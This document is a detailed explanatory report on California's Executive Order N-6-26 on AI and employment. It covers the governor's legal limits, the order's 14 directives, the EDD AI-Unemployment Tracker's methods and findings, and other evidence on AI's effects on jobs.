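# California's Executive Order N-6-26 on AI and Workers

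## What the order says and what it can compel

Executive Order N-6-26 is a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed on May 21, 2026. It contains 14 instructions, 13 of them to state bodies. It directs state agencies to measure how AI affects employment in California, look for early signs of job losses, and give the governor proposals on layoff notices, severance, retraining and the public uses of AI. It imposes no duties on private employers. The agencies mostly have to produce documents, and any proposal that requires a new law or new funding would then need the state Legislature's approval.

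### Why May 2026

On May 20, the day before the signing, Facebook's owner Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news site, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited AI in a memo to staff after the cuts. The payments company Block had also recently cited AI after laying off thousands. The networking equipment maker Cisco had announced nearly 4,000 job cuts earlier in May.

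None of this proves that AI took over the work of the people who left. HR Dive, a trade publication, described Meta as cutting staff while accelerating its AI efforts, and Cisco as restructuring to focus on AI and other growing businesses. Those descriptions fit companies moving money from salaries into AI at least as well as they fit software doing the old jobs.

Newsom was also under political pressure from unions. In February, the president of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, joined California union members and labor leaders from Democratic primary states in pledging to withdraw support from a 2028 Newsom presidential campaign unless he took steps to protect workers from AI. One of their grievances was that he had vetoed a bill to limit automated firing in the fall of 2025, calling the bill "overly broad" and "unfocused". The state Senate passed a revised version, SB 947, the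 No Robo Bosses Act, two days before he signed the order.

He had issued two earlier orders on AI, both about the state government's own use of it. Executive Order N-12-23, issued on September 6, 2023, dealt with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It required agencies to report on the technology's uses and risks, write purchasing guidelines, consider pilot projects and train state employees. Its provisions on workers chiefly covered state employees, and agencies had to set criteria by January 2025 for judging how generative AI affects the state workforce.

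Executive Order N-5-26, of March 30, 2026, concerned state purchasing. It gave state departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which companies seeking state contracts would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the May order as a change of focus from procurement to the labor market. The governor has less leverage there, because a state can set conditions for the companies it buys software from but has no comparable power over a company that merely employs people in California.

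### What a governor can order

Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the order but told CalMatters that "it's not enough to just study the issue". Her description of the order is fair, but her criticism of Newsom is only partly fair, because a California governor could not have ordered much more on his own authority.

The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992), quoting a 1980 opinion, describes an executive order as a formal written directive from the governor to subordinate officers about carrying out the law. The governor's power to issue one comes from the constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed and from a Government Code section that gives the governor supervision of all executive officers. The governor does not need a specific statute to issue an order, but may not use an order "to amend the effect of, or to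 qualify the operation of existing legislation".

The layoff-notice directive shows what the order can and cannot compel. California's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or Cal-WARN, requires employers to give 60 days' written notice of large layoffs, closures and relocations. Newsom could not lengthen that period or add a question about AI to the notice by executive order, but he could tell an agency to recommend changes, and he did. The duty on private employers came later through legislation, SB 951, which the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists among the laws he signed on September 30.

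An executive order also cannot appropriate money. The California Department of Finance's *Reading the Budget Act* explains that the state constitution lets money leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. Agencies therefore have to carry out the order with funds they already have. A proposal for subsidized jobs, for example, would have to wait for the Legislature to fund it. A recommendation that arrived in mid-November could still influence the next budget bill, which has to be introduced by January 10.

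Courts have enforced these limits even for the state's own employees. In December 2008, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered state employees to take two furlough days a month. In *Professional Engineers in Cal. Government v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the California Supreme Court upheld the program, but because of what the Legislature did afterwards. Courthouse News summarized the ruling as finding that the governor "lacked the power unilaterally to furlough state employees" when he issued the order.

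Emergencies are the large exception. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Newsom issued dozens of orders that changed statutes, including rules for the November 2020 election. In *Newsom v. Superior Court of Sutter County* (2021), the California Court of Appeal held that the state's Emergency Services Act allows a governor to issue "quasi-legislative" orders while a declared emergency lasts. In N-6-26, Newsom relied only on his ordinary powers. He declared no emergency over AI and jobs, and would have had trouble justifying one under the act, whose examples include fires, floods and epidemics.

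The law firm Akin wrote in *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026) that the order "does not have the force of law". That summary is right for employers but slightly understates the order's effect inside the executive branch, where agency heads receive it as an instruction from a superior. *A Governor Probably Can Stop Capital Cases by Executive Order*, a SCOCAblog article by fellows of the California Constitution Center, describes a subordinate officer's choices as complying or going to court.

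No one outside the government can enforce the order. In the closing clause, Newsom states that the order gives nobody a right they could enforce in court against the state, its agencies and officers, or "any other person". A laid-off worker therefore has no claim under the order against EDD, the state's unemployment agency, for a late dashboard, or against a former employer. Both earlier AI orders end with the same clause. If an agency misses a deadline, it is up to the governor to respond, and the order sets no penalty.

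The law firm Dechert warned in *Governor Newsom's AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order would affect employers indirectly, because plaintiffs would use the state's research on unequal effects and its new dashboard in discrimination suits. The research might help them, but the dashboard looks much less useful in court. According to the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market*, the dashboard shows trends by claimants' age, education, gender, race and ethnicity, industry and region. A plaintiff could learn something about an industry from such data but almost nothing about the company being sued.

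New legislation is the more plausible route, and Gonzalez's criticism is stronger on this point. Newsom could not impose duties on employers by executive order, but he could sign bills that did, and he vetoed one in 2025. On September 30, 2026, he signed its successor and SB 951.

### Who has to act

The order assigns the most work to the Labor and Workforce Development Agency, or Labor Agency, a cabinet-level body that oversees seven state departments, boards and panels. It leads or shares five of the 14 directives, including everything due in November. The agency includes the Employment Development Department, or EDD, which pays unemployment benefits, collects payroll taxes, receives layoff notices and publishes job data. According to the department's *EDD Services*, it keeps employment records for more than 17 million workers. Those records make EDD the natural choice for any attempt to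 count job losses.

The Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz) handles the directives on business adoption of AI and on worker ownership. The Government Operations Agency, which led the state's work under the 2023 order, handles the question of how to steer AI toward public purposes. The Jobs First Council is part of a program in which California paid for its regions to write their own economic plans. California's 45 local workforce boards run job centers and federally funded training.

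The directives refer repeatedly to *unemployment insurance*, which pays weekly benefits, out of taxes on employers, to eligible workers who lose a job through no fault of their own. Government agencies and forecasters already watch claims for these benefits as an early sign of a weakening labor market, as the California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) notes.

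EDD's dashboard, the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, sorts unemployment claims by *AI exposure*, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is already used for. Because the score is for a whole occupation, it doesn't show why a particular person lost a job. If bookkeeping scores high, a claim from a bookkeeper whose employer went bankrupt counts as AI-exposed, just like a claim from one who lost the job to software.

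### The 14 directives by deadline

The order sets some deadlines as calendar dates and others as a number of days from its signing on May 21. Ninety days from signing is August 19, and 180 days is November 17. The table uses the order's paragraph numbers, and paragraph 3 takes up four rows because it contains four separate tasks.

| Deadline | Paragraph | Who acts | Task | Who receives the result |
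|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 19, 2026 | 1 | Labor Agency, GO-Biz, Department of Finance | Review research on how AI and other technology affect work in California, including unequal effects on demographic groups, and on early warning signals | The governor |
| August 19, 2026 | 7 | EDD | Launch a dashboard of AI's effects on employment by sector, using unemployment insurance data | Not stated |
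| October 15, 2026 | 4 | Labor Agency | Review how collective bargaining deals with AI and other new technology | Not stated |
| October 15, 2026 | 5 | Labor Agency; EDD with local workforce boards | Review whether training programs suit growing industries; write an AI playbook for helping dislocated workers | Not stated |
| October 15, 2026 | 9 | Government Operations Agency | Offer options for encouraging AI that serves the public good | The governor |
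| November 17, 2026 | 2 | Labor Agency | Recommend changes to Cal-WARN, so that it gives early warning of industry trends | The governor |
| November 17, 2026 | 3(a) | Labor Agency | Review severance, stock and other support for displaced workers, including subsidized jobs and foreign practice | The governor |
| November 17, 2026 | 3(b) | Labor Agency | Write a workplan for raising awareness of and enrollment in Work Sharing and similar programs | The governor |
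| November 17, 2026 | 3(c) | Labor Agency with the governor's service office | Identify, promote and enhance service opportunities for the long-term unemployed and others facing disruption | Not stated |
| November 17, 2026 | 3(d) | Labor Agency with the Jobs First Council | Recommend better links between unemployed workers and training | The governor |
| Twice a year through 2027 | 6 | EDD | Summarize what businesses report about technology's part in hiring and staffing decisions | Readers of the California Labor Market Review |
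| None | 8 | Jobs First Council | Work with local leaders in regions with persistently high unemployment | Not stated |
| None | 10 | GO-Biz and its small-business office | Evaluate and, where appropriate, support worker ownership of companies | Not stated |
| None | 11 | GO-Biz | Help businesses adopt "opportunity AI" | Not stated |
| None | 12 | Colleges and universities | Evaluate preparation for new technology and on-the-job training (a request) | Not stated |
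| None | 13 | Health and Human Services Agency with others | Use one online platform to help Californians find services they may qualify for | Not stated |
| None | 14 | All departments and agencies | Work in the findings of Engaged California, the state's public-consultation platform | Not stated |

Work Sharing, which the order calls Work Share, pays partial unemployment benefits to employees when their employer cuts hours instead of laying people off. In the preamble, Newsom calls existing programs of this kind "currently underutilized", which is why the Labor Agency must produce a plan to enroll more employers and workers.

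The October 15 deadline may not cover the AI playbook. It appears in the first sentence of paragraph 5 and applies to the Labor Agency's training review. The next sentence assigns the playbook to EDD and gives no date. Akin read the deadline as covering both, which is probably what Newsom intended, but EDD could cite the wording to defend a later delivery.

### How firm the instructions are

The order's verbs differ in how much they require. EDD "shall launch" a dashboard, and anyone can check whether it did. The Governor of California's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026) records that the dashboard went live on June 25. "Shall submit" and "shall provide" also require something definite, a document delivered to the governor by a set date. "Shall review" is weaker. Paragraph 4 requires the Labor Agency to review how unions and employers handle new technology in collective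 bargaining, but it doesn't mention a report or anyone who would receive one. The agency could comply by holding a few meetings and writing a memo it never shares.

GO-Biz has even more latitude. It "shall evaluate and, where appropriate, support" opportunities for worker ownership, so it decides whether support is appropriate. It must also promote "opportunity AI" in its work on business adoption, but Newsom left that term undefined, as Akin pointed out. Four of the 14 paragraphs also contain "to the extent practicable", including the one on using what the public said through Engaged California.

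Paragraph 12 uses the words "are requested to" for colleges and universities, the only institutions that the order asks to act. Schwarzenegger used the same verb in his 2008 furlough order for "other entities of state government not under my direct executive authority", according to a case summary by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Governors usually make requests like this when they lack the authority to command, and a university can ignore paragraph 12 without violating the order.

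Paragraph 9's language is stronger than its legal effect. It allows the Government Operations Agency to recommend options that include "mandatory programs" to direct part of AI companies' revenue toward beneficial uses that the market would not support. Imposing such a program would almost certainly require legislation, because, as SCOCAblog's *The Governor's Powers Under the Emergency Services Act* explains, levying taxes and passing laws are core functions of the Legislature.

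The larger gap for anyone outside Sacramento is that no directive requires the governor or the agencies to release the six products in the table that go to him. The sentence near the end of N-6-26 about "widespread publicity" applies to the order itself, not to these products. Newsom wrote publication into earlier orders when he wanted it. In 2023 he told security agencies to make public recommendations on threats to infrastructure, where appropriate, and in March 2026 he told the Government Operations Agency and others to "publish" a toolkit on limiting data collection.

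The agencies may release them anyway. The California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*, a page of results from the 2023 order, includes a July 2024 report on preparing the state workforce for generative AI. But publication is still the administration's choice. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and EDD's summaries of business feedback are supposed to continue through December 2027, so his successor could stop them.

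### Two common misreadings

The Cal-WARN review is due 180 days from signing, or November 17. Dechert's alert wrongly lists it among the tasks due by October 15. That date applies to the reviews of bargaining and training and to the options on AI for the public good. Akin's alert and StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom signs executive order to prepare workforce for AI disruption* both give the correct period.

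The Labor Agency's recommendations on Cal-WARN were due too late for the 2026 session, because the Legislature had only until August 31 to pass bills for the year. Legislators acted without them, and Newsom signed SB 951, which requires new disclosures about AI in layoff notices, seven weeks before the recommendations were due.

The other misreading started with the press release that accompanied the signing, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), which lists "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state will explore. Universal basic capital means giving everyone a stake in assets that produce income, such as shares in a fund, rather than regular cash payments. The phrase does not appear in the order. The closest directive is paragraph 10, on worker ownership, which would help only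 people who work for a company that adopts it. Paragraph 3(a) also mentions stock, but as something a displaced worker might receive along with severance. An agency could still propose universal basic capital to Newsom, but the order does not instruct any agency to do so.

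## Tracking job losses through unemployment claims

EDD launched the tracker almost eight weeks before the order's August 19 deadline. EDD built the dashboard with the California Policy Lab, a nonpartisan research institute at the University of California. The lab developed the method and analyzes each month's data.

### From claim form to exposure group

People applying to the California Employment Development Department (EDD) for unemployment benefits pick their occupation from a drop-down list, and EDD doesn't verify the choice. They also give their age, education level, gender, race or ethnicity, and county of residence. Their industry comes from employer reports.

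The lab then assigns the occupation two AI exposure scores, one for potential exposure and one for observed exposure. On each score, the top quarter counts as high exposure, the middle half as moderate, and the bottom quarter as low.

| Group | Potential exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.49 and above | 0.107 and above |
| Moderate | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.011 to 0.106 |
| Low | Below 0.12 | Below 0.011 |

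Customer service representatives and software developers are in the high group, and heavy truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the low one.

The last step is to add up each month's initial claims in each group. These include first-time applications and "additional" claims, from people who went back to work and then reopened an earlier claim within the same benefit year. Users can see the number of claims, each group's share and the average score, and can split the figures by claimants' personal details, industry and 14 regions. The data go back to January 2017, but the charts leave out March 2020 to January 2022 because the pandemic surge would dwarf the figures for other months.

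The cut-offs stay fixed from month to month, so the high group's share can rise or fall. If the lab re-ranked the claims each month, the high group would always contain about a quarter of them.

### Potential exposure

The potential score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI and two other institutions. The researchers assessed whether a language model, the kind of AI that runs OpenAI's ChatGPT, could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality. They did this for 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations, using a US Department of Labor database called O\*NET. A task scores 1 if the model alone would save that much time, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 if neither would be enough. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model both made these judgments.

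The California Policy Lab averages the task scores for each occupation, giving more weight to important tasks. In its simplified example, a gambling cage operator, who exchanges chips for cash at a casino, has three equally important tasks. The scores are 1 for recording sales, 0.5 for making sales, because it involves handling chips, and 0 for logging phone calls. The average is 0.5, which is just enough to put the occupation in the high group.

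California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) explains that a score of 0.5 means AI could affect about half of a job's tasks. That is a fair rule of thumb, but an occupation would also score 0.5 if every task needed extra software.

Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. If AI lets a translator finish a document in half the time, the agency may cut staff or take on twice as many documents, but the occupation's score is the same either way. The raters also knew more about language models than about most of the occupations they were rating, as the researchers acknowledged. They based their ratings on the models of early 2023, which were far weaker than today's, so some occupations that scored low then would probably score higher now.

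### Observed exposure

The observed score uses records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to O\*NET tasks. The California Policy Lab divides each task's share of all conversations among the occupations that include the task, then adds up each occupation's portions to get its score.

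The cut-off of 0.107 appears to be a percentage, so an occupation needs only about 0.1% of Claude use to count as highly exposed. If the cut-off were 10.7%, computer programmers would miss it, because they account for only 6.16% of Claude use in the lab's table. The rule of thumb about half of a job's tasks doesn't apply to this score.

The two scores often differ (their correlation across occupations is 0.55). Data entry keyers have a potential score of 0.893, among the ten highest, but account for only 0.02% of Claude use. Employers may not have adopted AI for data entry, or they may use a different product.

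The second explanation is a serious problem for the observed score, because Handa and colleagues left out Anthropic's business customers. A company that replaced its data entry staff with an automated system running on Claude would not have appeared in their records, but a person asking Claude for diet advice might have, which would have raised the score for dietitians. They also classified 57% of conversations as helping a person do or learn something and 43% as handing the task to Claude, and the tracker's score counts both kinds equally.

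Anthropic released a newer version of the measure in March 2026 that includes business use. The California Policy Lab reran the statewide analysis with it and again found no break in the trend for any exposure group. That makes the age of the original data less worrying, though the tracker still listed the original cut-offs in early December 2026. Keeping the old scores does avoid jumps in the high-exposure share that could come from rescoring occupations every few months rather than from job losses.

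EDD's coarse occupation codes are a less obvious weakness. They come from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an older federal classification, and the lab uses only their first three digits. One three-digit code can cover many modern occupations, so the lab averages their scores, weighted by how many Californians worked in each in May 2021. Code 219, for example, covers bookkeeping clerks, with a potential score of 0.802, stock clerks, at 0.182, and sports umpires, at 0.313. Everyone who files under it gets 0.533, which is in the high group, so a layoff of stock clerks would look like a layoff of highly exposed workers. This averaging mostly blurs the difference between groups, which would make a real effect of AI harder to see.

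### Reading counts and shares together

The share can mislead. Suppose a county has 1,000 claims one October and 800 the next because builders and farms had a good year and laid off fewer people.

| Claims | First October | Second October |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure | 300 | 280 |
| Moderate exposure | 400 | 320 |
| Low exposure | 300 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 |
| High-exposure share | 30% | 35% |

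The high-exposure share of claims has risen by five percentage points, even though 20 fewer people from highly exposed occupations filed. Readers could easily mistake the higher share for job losses from AI. In a recession, they could make the opposite mistake, because high-exposure claims could rise while their share fell if construction was losing jobs even faster.

The tracker also doesn't divide claims by the number of people working in each group, so if California gains programmers, more of them will file claims even if each one's risk of losing a job stays the same. This matters most for comparisons over many years, such as the lab's comparison with the years before the pandemic.

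### The first findings

The California Policy Lab found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. On the potential score, the high group accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, which the lab said was not a statistically significant difference. Claims from all three groups moved roughly in parallel after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Stricter definitions of high exposure, down to the top 1% of scores, produced sharper spikes but the same overall trend.

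The lab did find early signs in three overlapping groups. Among people with bachelor's degrees, high-exposure claims rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still around 16,000 in May 2026. Part of the initial rise was probably seasonal, since claims tend to peak in July. California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026), the launch press release, attributes almost the same figures to people with master's degrees and PhDs. The report's version must be right, because in 2023–2025 bachelor's holders filed 32.3% of high-exposure claims and people with higher degrees filed only 13.7%, which is about 7,000 of the roughly 50,000 claims a month.

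In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from occupations with high observed exposure rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. High-exposure claims also jumped in 2023 in two industries with many technology jobs, Information and Professional Services. They stayed high in Professional Services, but in Information they had fallen back to their level before generative AI, according to the press release.

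All of this could have happened without AI. Technology companies hired rapidly during the remote-work boom and then cut jobs. The people they laid off were mostly educated, often lived in the Bay Area and worked in occupations with high exposure scores. Interest rates were also high. The average exposure of Bay Area claims started to rise several months before ChatGPT came out, so something other than ChatGPT must have started the rise.

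The California Policy Lab's best argument that AI played some role is that unemployment claims were still high in May 2026. A correction after pandemic hiring explains the 2023 claims well, but is a weaker explanation for claims that stayed high this long. The argument is reasonable, but the recovery in the Information sector counts against it, because the lab expected AI's effects to appear early in the technology sector.

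In the technical appendix, the California Policy Lab tracked how the gap in claims between pairs of groups changed each month relative to November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. High-exposure claims in the Bay Area and in the rest of California followed similar paths before the release and then separated, which the lab considers some of its strongest evidence. The later gap between high- and low-exposure claims among graduates is harder to interpret because the two were already on different paths. Ordinary margins of error can't be calculated because the method has only one number per group per month, and the lab presents the results as descriptions rather than estimates of what ChatGPT caused.

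The lab found no large differences by age, gender, race or ethnicity. Asian claimants came closest to being an exception. Their high-exposure claims rose by more than 25% through July 2023 and stayed elevated through May 2026. Their low-exposure claims also rose, but by less.

### The October 2026 figures

In October 2026, the latest month reported, high-exposure claims fell 1.3% on the potential score, from about 50,500 to 49,800, and 2.0% on the observed score, from about 65,800 to 64,500, according to California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). The counts are seasonally adjusted three-month averages. The lab judged the change to be within the range of recent fluctuations, as it had for each monthly change since July.

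The lab reported that seasonally adjusted claims rose modestly in September, but the unadjusted averages it published alongside fell by 4.4% on the potential score and 9.1% on the observed score. Comparing September's unadjusted figures with October's adjusted ones would give a meaningless trend.

### Whose job losses are missing

Many people who lose work never file a claim. The California Employment Development Department lists people who don't know about the benefits, find another job quickly, leave the labor force, or are ineligible because of their legal status. Self-employed people, including gig workers, don't qualify, so claims data won't include a freelance illustrator whose clients have all switched to an image generator.

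High earners may not bother to claim, because the benefit is at most $450 a week for up to 26 weeks. The California Policy Lab responds that exposed workers do file in large numbers, citing its 30.3% figure. But about half of the high-exposure claims in 2023–2025 came from people without a bachelor's degree, so many of those who file aren't highly paid professionals.

The gap is widest for people starting their careers. New graduates usually haven't earned enough to qualify for benefits. The dashboard's charts also leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because their small numbers make the data noisy, though the downloadable file includes them. The lab points out that its finding of no unusual rise among younger claimants therefore doesn't contradict studies of payrolls and hiring, such as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026). That paper's results are early descriptive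 indicators rather than causal estimates.

An employer can also shrink a department without laying off anyone. If a company has 20 paralegals and doesn't replace the five who leave, it has five fewer jobs, but no one files an unemployment claim. AI could reduce employment this way for years without increasing the claims counted by the tracker.

The California Policy Lab states in its answers to common questions that no existing dataset can definitively identify whether AI caused a particular person's job loss. In Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026), Ben Hyman, one of the report's authors, called the tool "a way to add some evidence to the conversation". The exposure scores can also hide AI's part in a layoff. If a company cuts its warehouse staff to pay for AI equipment, the workers' claims count as low exposure.

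### How large a layoff would show

The California Policy Lab tested the method on six large employers that had publicly announced AI-driven mass layoffs, with cuts between March 2024 and April 2025. It took the planned layoff dates from the companies' legally required notices and counted claims from their former employees. Claims across the six companies had been about 100 a week. They jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially among highly exposed workers, and stayed high for several weeks. After allowing for normal turnover, the lab estimated that 58% of the affected employees filed within 10 weeks.

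This shows that laid-off workers in exposed occupations file unemployment claims quickly. It is much weaker evidence that the public dashboard would detect an AI layoff that nobody had announced, because the researchers knew which companies to examine and when, whereas the dashboard doesn't identify employers. A software company that cut staff because it had lost its biggest customer would also have produced the same jump in claims.

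The 58% figure allows a rough estimate of the tracker's sensitivity. Suppose California employers lay off 5,000 highly exposed workers in one month because of AI. About 2,900 would file claims within 10 weeks, adding roughly 970 a month to the three-month average. That is 2% of the 49,800 high-exposure claims in October's figures, about the size of an ordinary monthly fluctuation. To raise the average by 10%, employers would have to lay off about 26,000 such workers within a few weeks of each other. So thousands of Californians could already be losing their jobs to AI without any visible change in the statewide line.

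Regional and industry figures should be more sensitive, since the same 5,000 layoffs would be much more noticeable in the Bay Area alone. But EDD withholds figures for categories with very few claims, and industry data arrive late. According to the notes to the lab's June 2026 report, the latest available industry data were from the second quarter of 2025. That lag makes them less useful for the dashboard, since the order specifically called for data by sector.

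### What would count as a warning

California's governor announced the tracker as an early warning system that would show where people need job-search support, retraining or guidance on health coverage. The California Employment Development Department's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) describes the same uses. Neither the governor nor the department named a level of claims that would require an agency to act. The lab's monthly updates compare each change with recent fluctuations, but this comparison is descriptive and does not trigger any action.

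A convincing warning of job losses from AI would require high-exposure claims to rise in number as well as share, after seasonal adjustment and on both exposure scores, while low-exposure claims from people with similar education in the same region stayed flat. The warning would be more persuasive if the rise came from outside the technology sector. For example, the end of the pandemic technology boom would not easily explain a surge in Finance and Insurance, which consistently has the largest share of high-exposure claims on the potential score. Someone would still have to ask employers what had changed, because a banking downturn could produce the same pattern.

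The data usually come out two to three weeks after the month ends, but the averaging delays the signal. If a wave of layoffs had begun on October 1, 2026, only one of the three months averaged in the October figures, due on November 12, would have included the resulting claims. The first average to cover only months after the layoffs began would be December's, due on January 14, 2027, 15 weeks after the first people lost their jobs. If EDD then waited for three unusual readings in a row, it would have the third around mid-March. By then, most people who had filed in early October and not found work would be close to the end of their 26 weeks of benefits.

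## What other data show about AI and jobs

The tracker misses graduates who never find a first job, freelancers whose clients leave, and jobs that employers leave unfilled. Other data cover some of these losses, and the order first directed three agencies to review the research based on those data. According to the newest evidence, AI has not measurably reduced total employment, but young workers in occupations exposed to AI have fallen well behind others their age, and AI is probably part of the reason.

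| Data | What they can detect | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Falling headcount by age and occupation, including posts nobody refilled | Freelancers, and the reason for the fall |
| Household surveys | Unemployment, self-employment and people leaving the labor force | Changes in small groups, which have few respondents |
| Job postings | Employers cutting back on hiring before headcount falls | Whether anyone got the job |
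| Employer surveys | Plans and reasons, including decisions not to hire | Anything managers don't know or won't admit |
| Layoff announcements | The reason an employer gives in public | Quiet cuts and hiring freezes |

### Payroll records

The clearest sign of harm comes from the records of ADP, which Fortune (2026) describes as the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used ADP data on millions of workers through June 2026 to compare them by age and by the AI exposure of their occupations. It found no widespread, economy-wide job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

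The 19% figure compares how employment changed for young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations. It is not the share who lost their jobs. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers. If the less exposed group grows to 110 and the exposed group shrinks to 89, the gap is 19%, although the exposed group has only 11 fewer jobs. Employers could cause that decline by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone.

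The researchers' estimate rose from 13% in the first version, in August 2025, to 16% in a later version, which *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) quotes. Changes in method could account for part of the rise, but the researchers report that the gap itself has widened steadily. *AB 2545* (2026), a bill analysis that the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement wrote for legislators, quotes a news story that mistakenly calls the 13% a drop in entry-level hiring. The researchers measured how many people were employed.

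The main rival explanation is higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, as it is for the tracker's early signs. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues respond by comparing workers within the same company. If high interest rates force a company to shrink, its young employees who are less exposed to AI should lose jobs too. But the gap remained after the researchers allowed for company-wide shocks.

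That comparison works for a shock that affects every job in a company about equally. It works less well if high rates lead a company to cancel new software projects, which employ junior programmers, and keep its warehouse crew. The timing is also a problem, because *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the decline to before ChatGPT's release. If that is right, something else must have started the decline, as with the Bay Area's unemployment claims.

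The gap's early start doesn't explain why it was still widening in mid-2026, more than four years after the pandemic hiring boom. Over-hiring should also have left many experienced programmers exposed to layoffs, but they show no comparable gap. However, junior workers tend to suffer first in any slowdown, so the age pattern is not conclusive. AI probably accounts for some of the 19%, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

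### Household surveys

Household survey data show no nationwide link between AI exposure and unemployment, according to estimates by the Budget Lab at Yale University that the California Policy Lab cites. The estimates use the Current Population Survey, the monthly federal survey of roughly 60,000 households that produces the unemployment rate. Interviewers ask whether people are working and what they do, so the survey includes the self-employed and people who never claim benefits.

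Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, also examined the survey and found no systematic differences in employment patterns between more and less exposed occupations, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment.

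These results don't contradict the payroll study. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an exposed occupation. If their employment falls by 19% and nobody else's changes, total employment in the occupation falls by 1.5%. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from sampling error in a household survey, especially within one state.

Average gains can also hide losses. According to the same review of labor-demand research, Johnston and Makridis (2025) found that employment and total wages rose on average in sectors more exposed to AI but fell where AI substituted for workers most directly.

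The headline jobs figures are even less help, because they don't show whether AI had any part in a change. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4%. The jobs figure comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households.

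### Job postings and freelance work

Job postings should give the earliest warning, because an employer that expects AI to do junior work can stop advertising junior jobs long before its headcount falls. Consistent with this, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a British study in which firms with high AI exposure slowed new hiring, particularly for junior positions.

Rising interest rates are an especially serious rival explanation for falling job postings, since employers can withdraw an advertisement as soon as borrowing becomes more expensive. Postings for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* points out that a drop in total demand for work exposed to AI reveals little about AI if an economic slowdown explains part of the drop. It therefore helps to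 examine what employers ask for as well as how often they advertise. Fewer postings for paralegals would be better evidence of AI's effect if the remaining ones also stopped listing document review and other tasks that AI can do.

The timing of AI's effects is easier to judge on freelance platforms, where clients can stop buying articles from one week to the next, with no notice period or severance. A study in the international report found that four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one platform had declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Other research in the report found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%, a difference that a general downturn would not easily explain.

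However, the platform results are old and concern early models far less capable than those of 2026. They show that AI can replace paid work quickly, but they are less useful for measuring how much it has replaced since.

### What employers report

Surveying employers is the most direct way to ask about the causes of layoffs. *SB 951* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the layoff-notice bill, cites a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a résumé website. In the poll, 55% of companies expected further layoffs in 2026, and 44% of those, or about 24% of all the companies, named AI as a top driver.

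The same poll undermines those answers, since 59% of respondents admitted emphasizing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". One poll by a résumé site can't show how common this is among US employers, but it is a reason to distrust announcements that blame AI.

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It tallies the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, 21% of the total. BenefitsPRO (2025) gives the figures for the same months of 2025.

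| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | About 680,000 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 21% |

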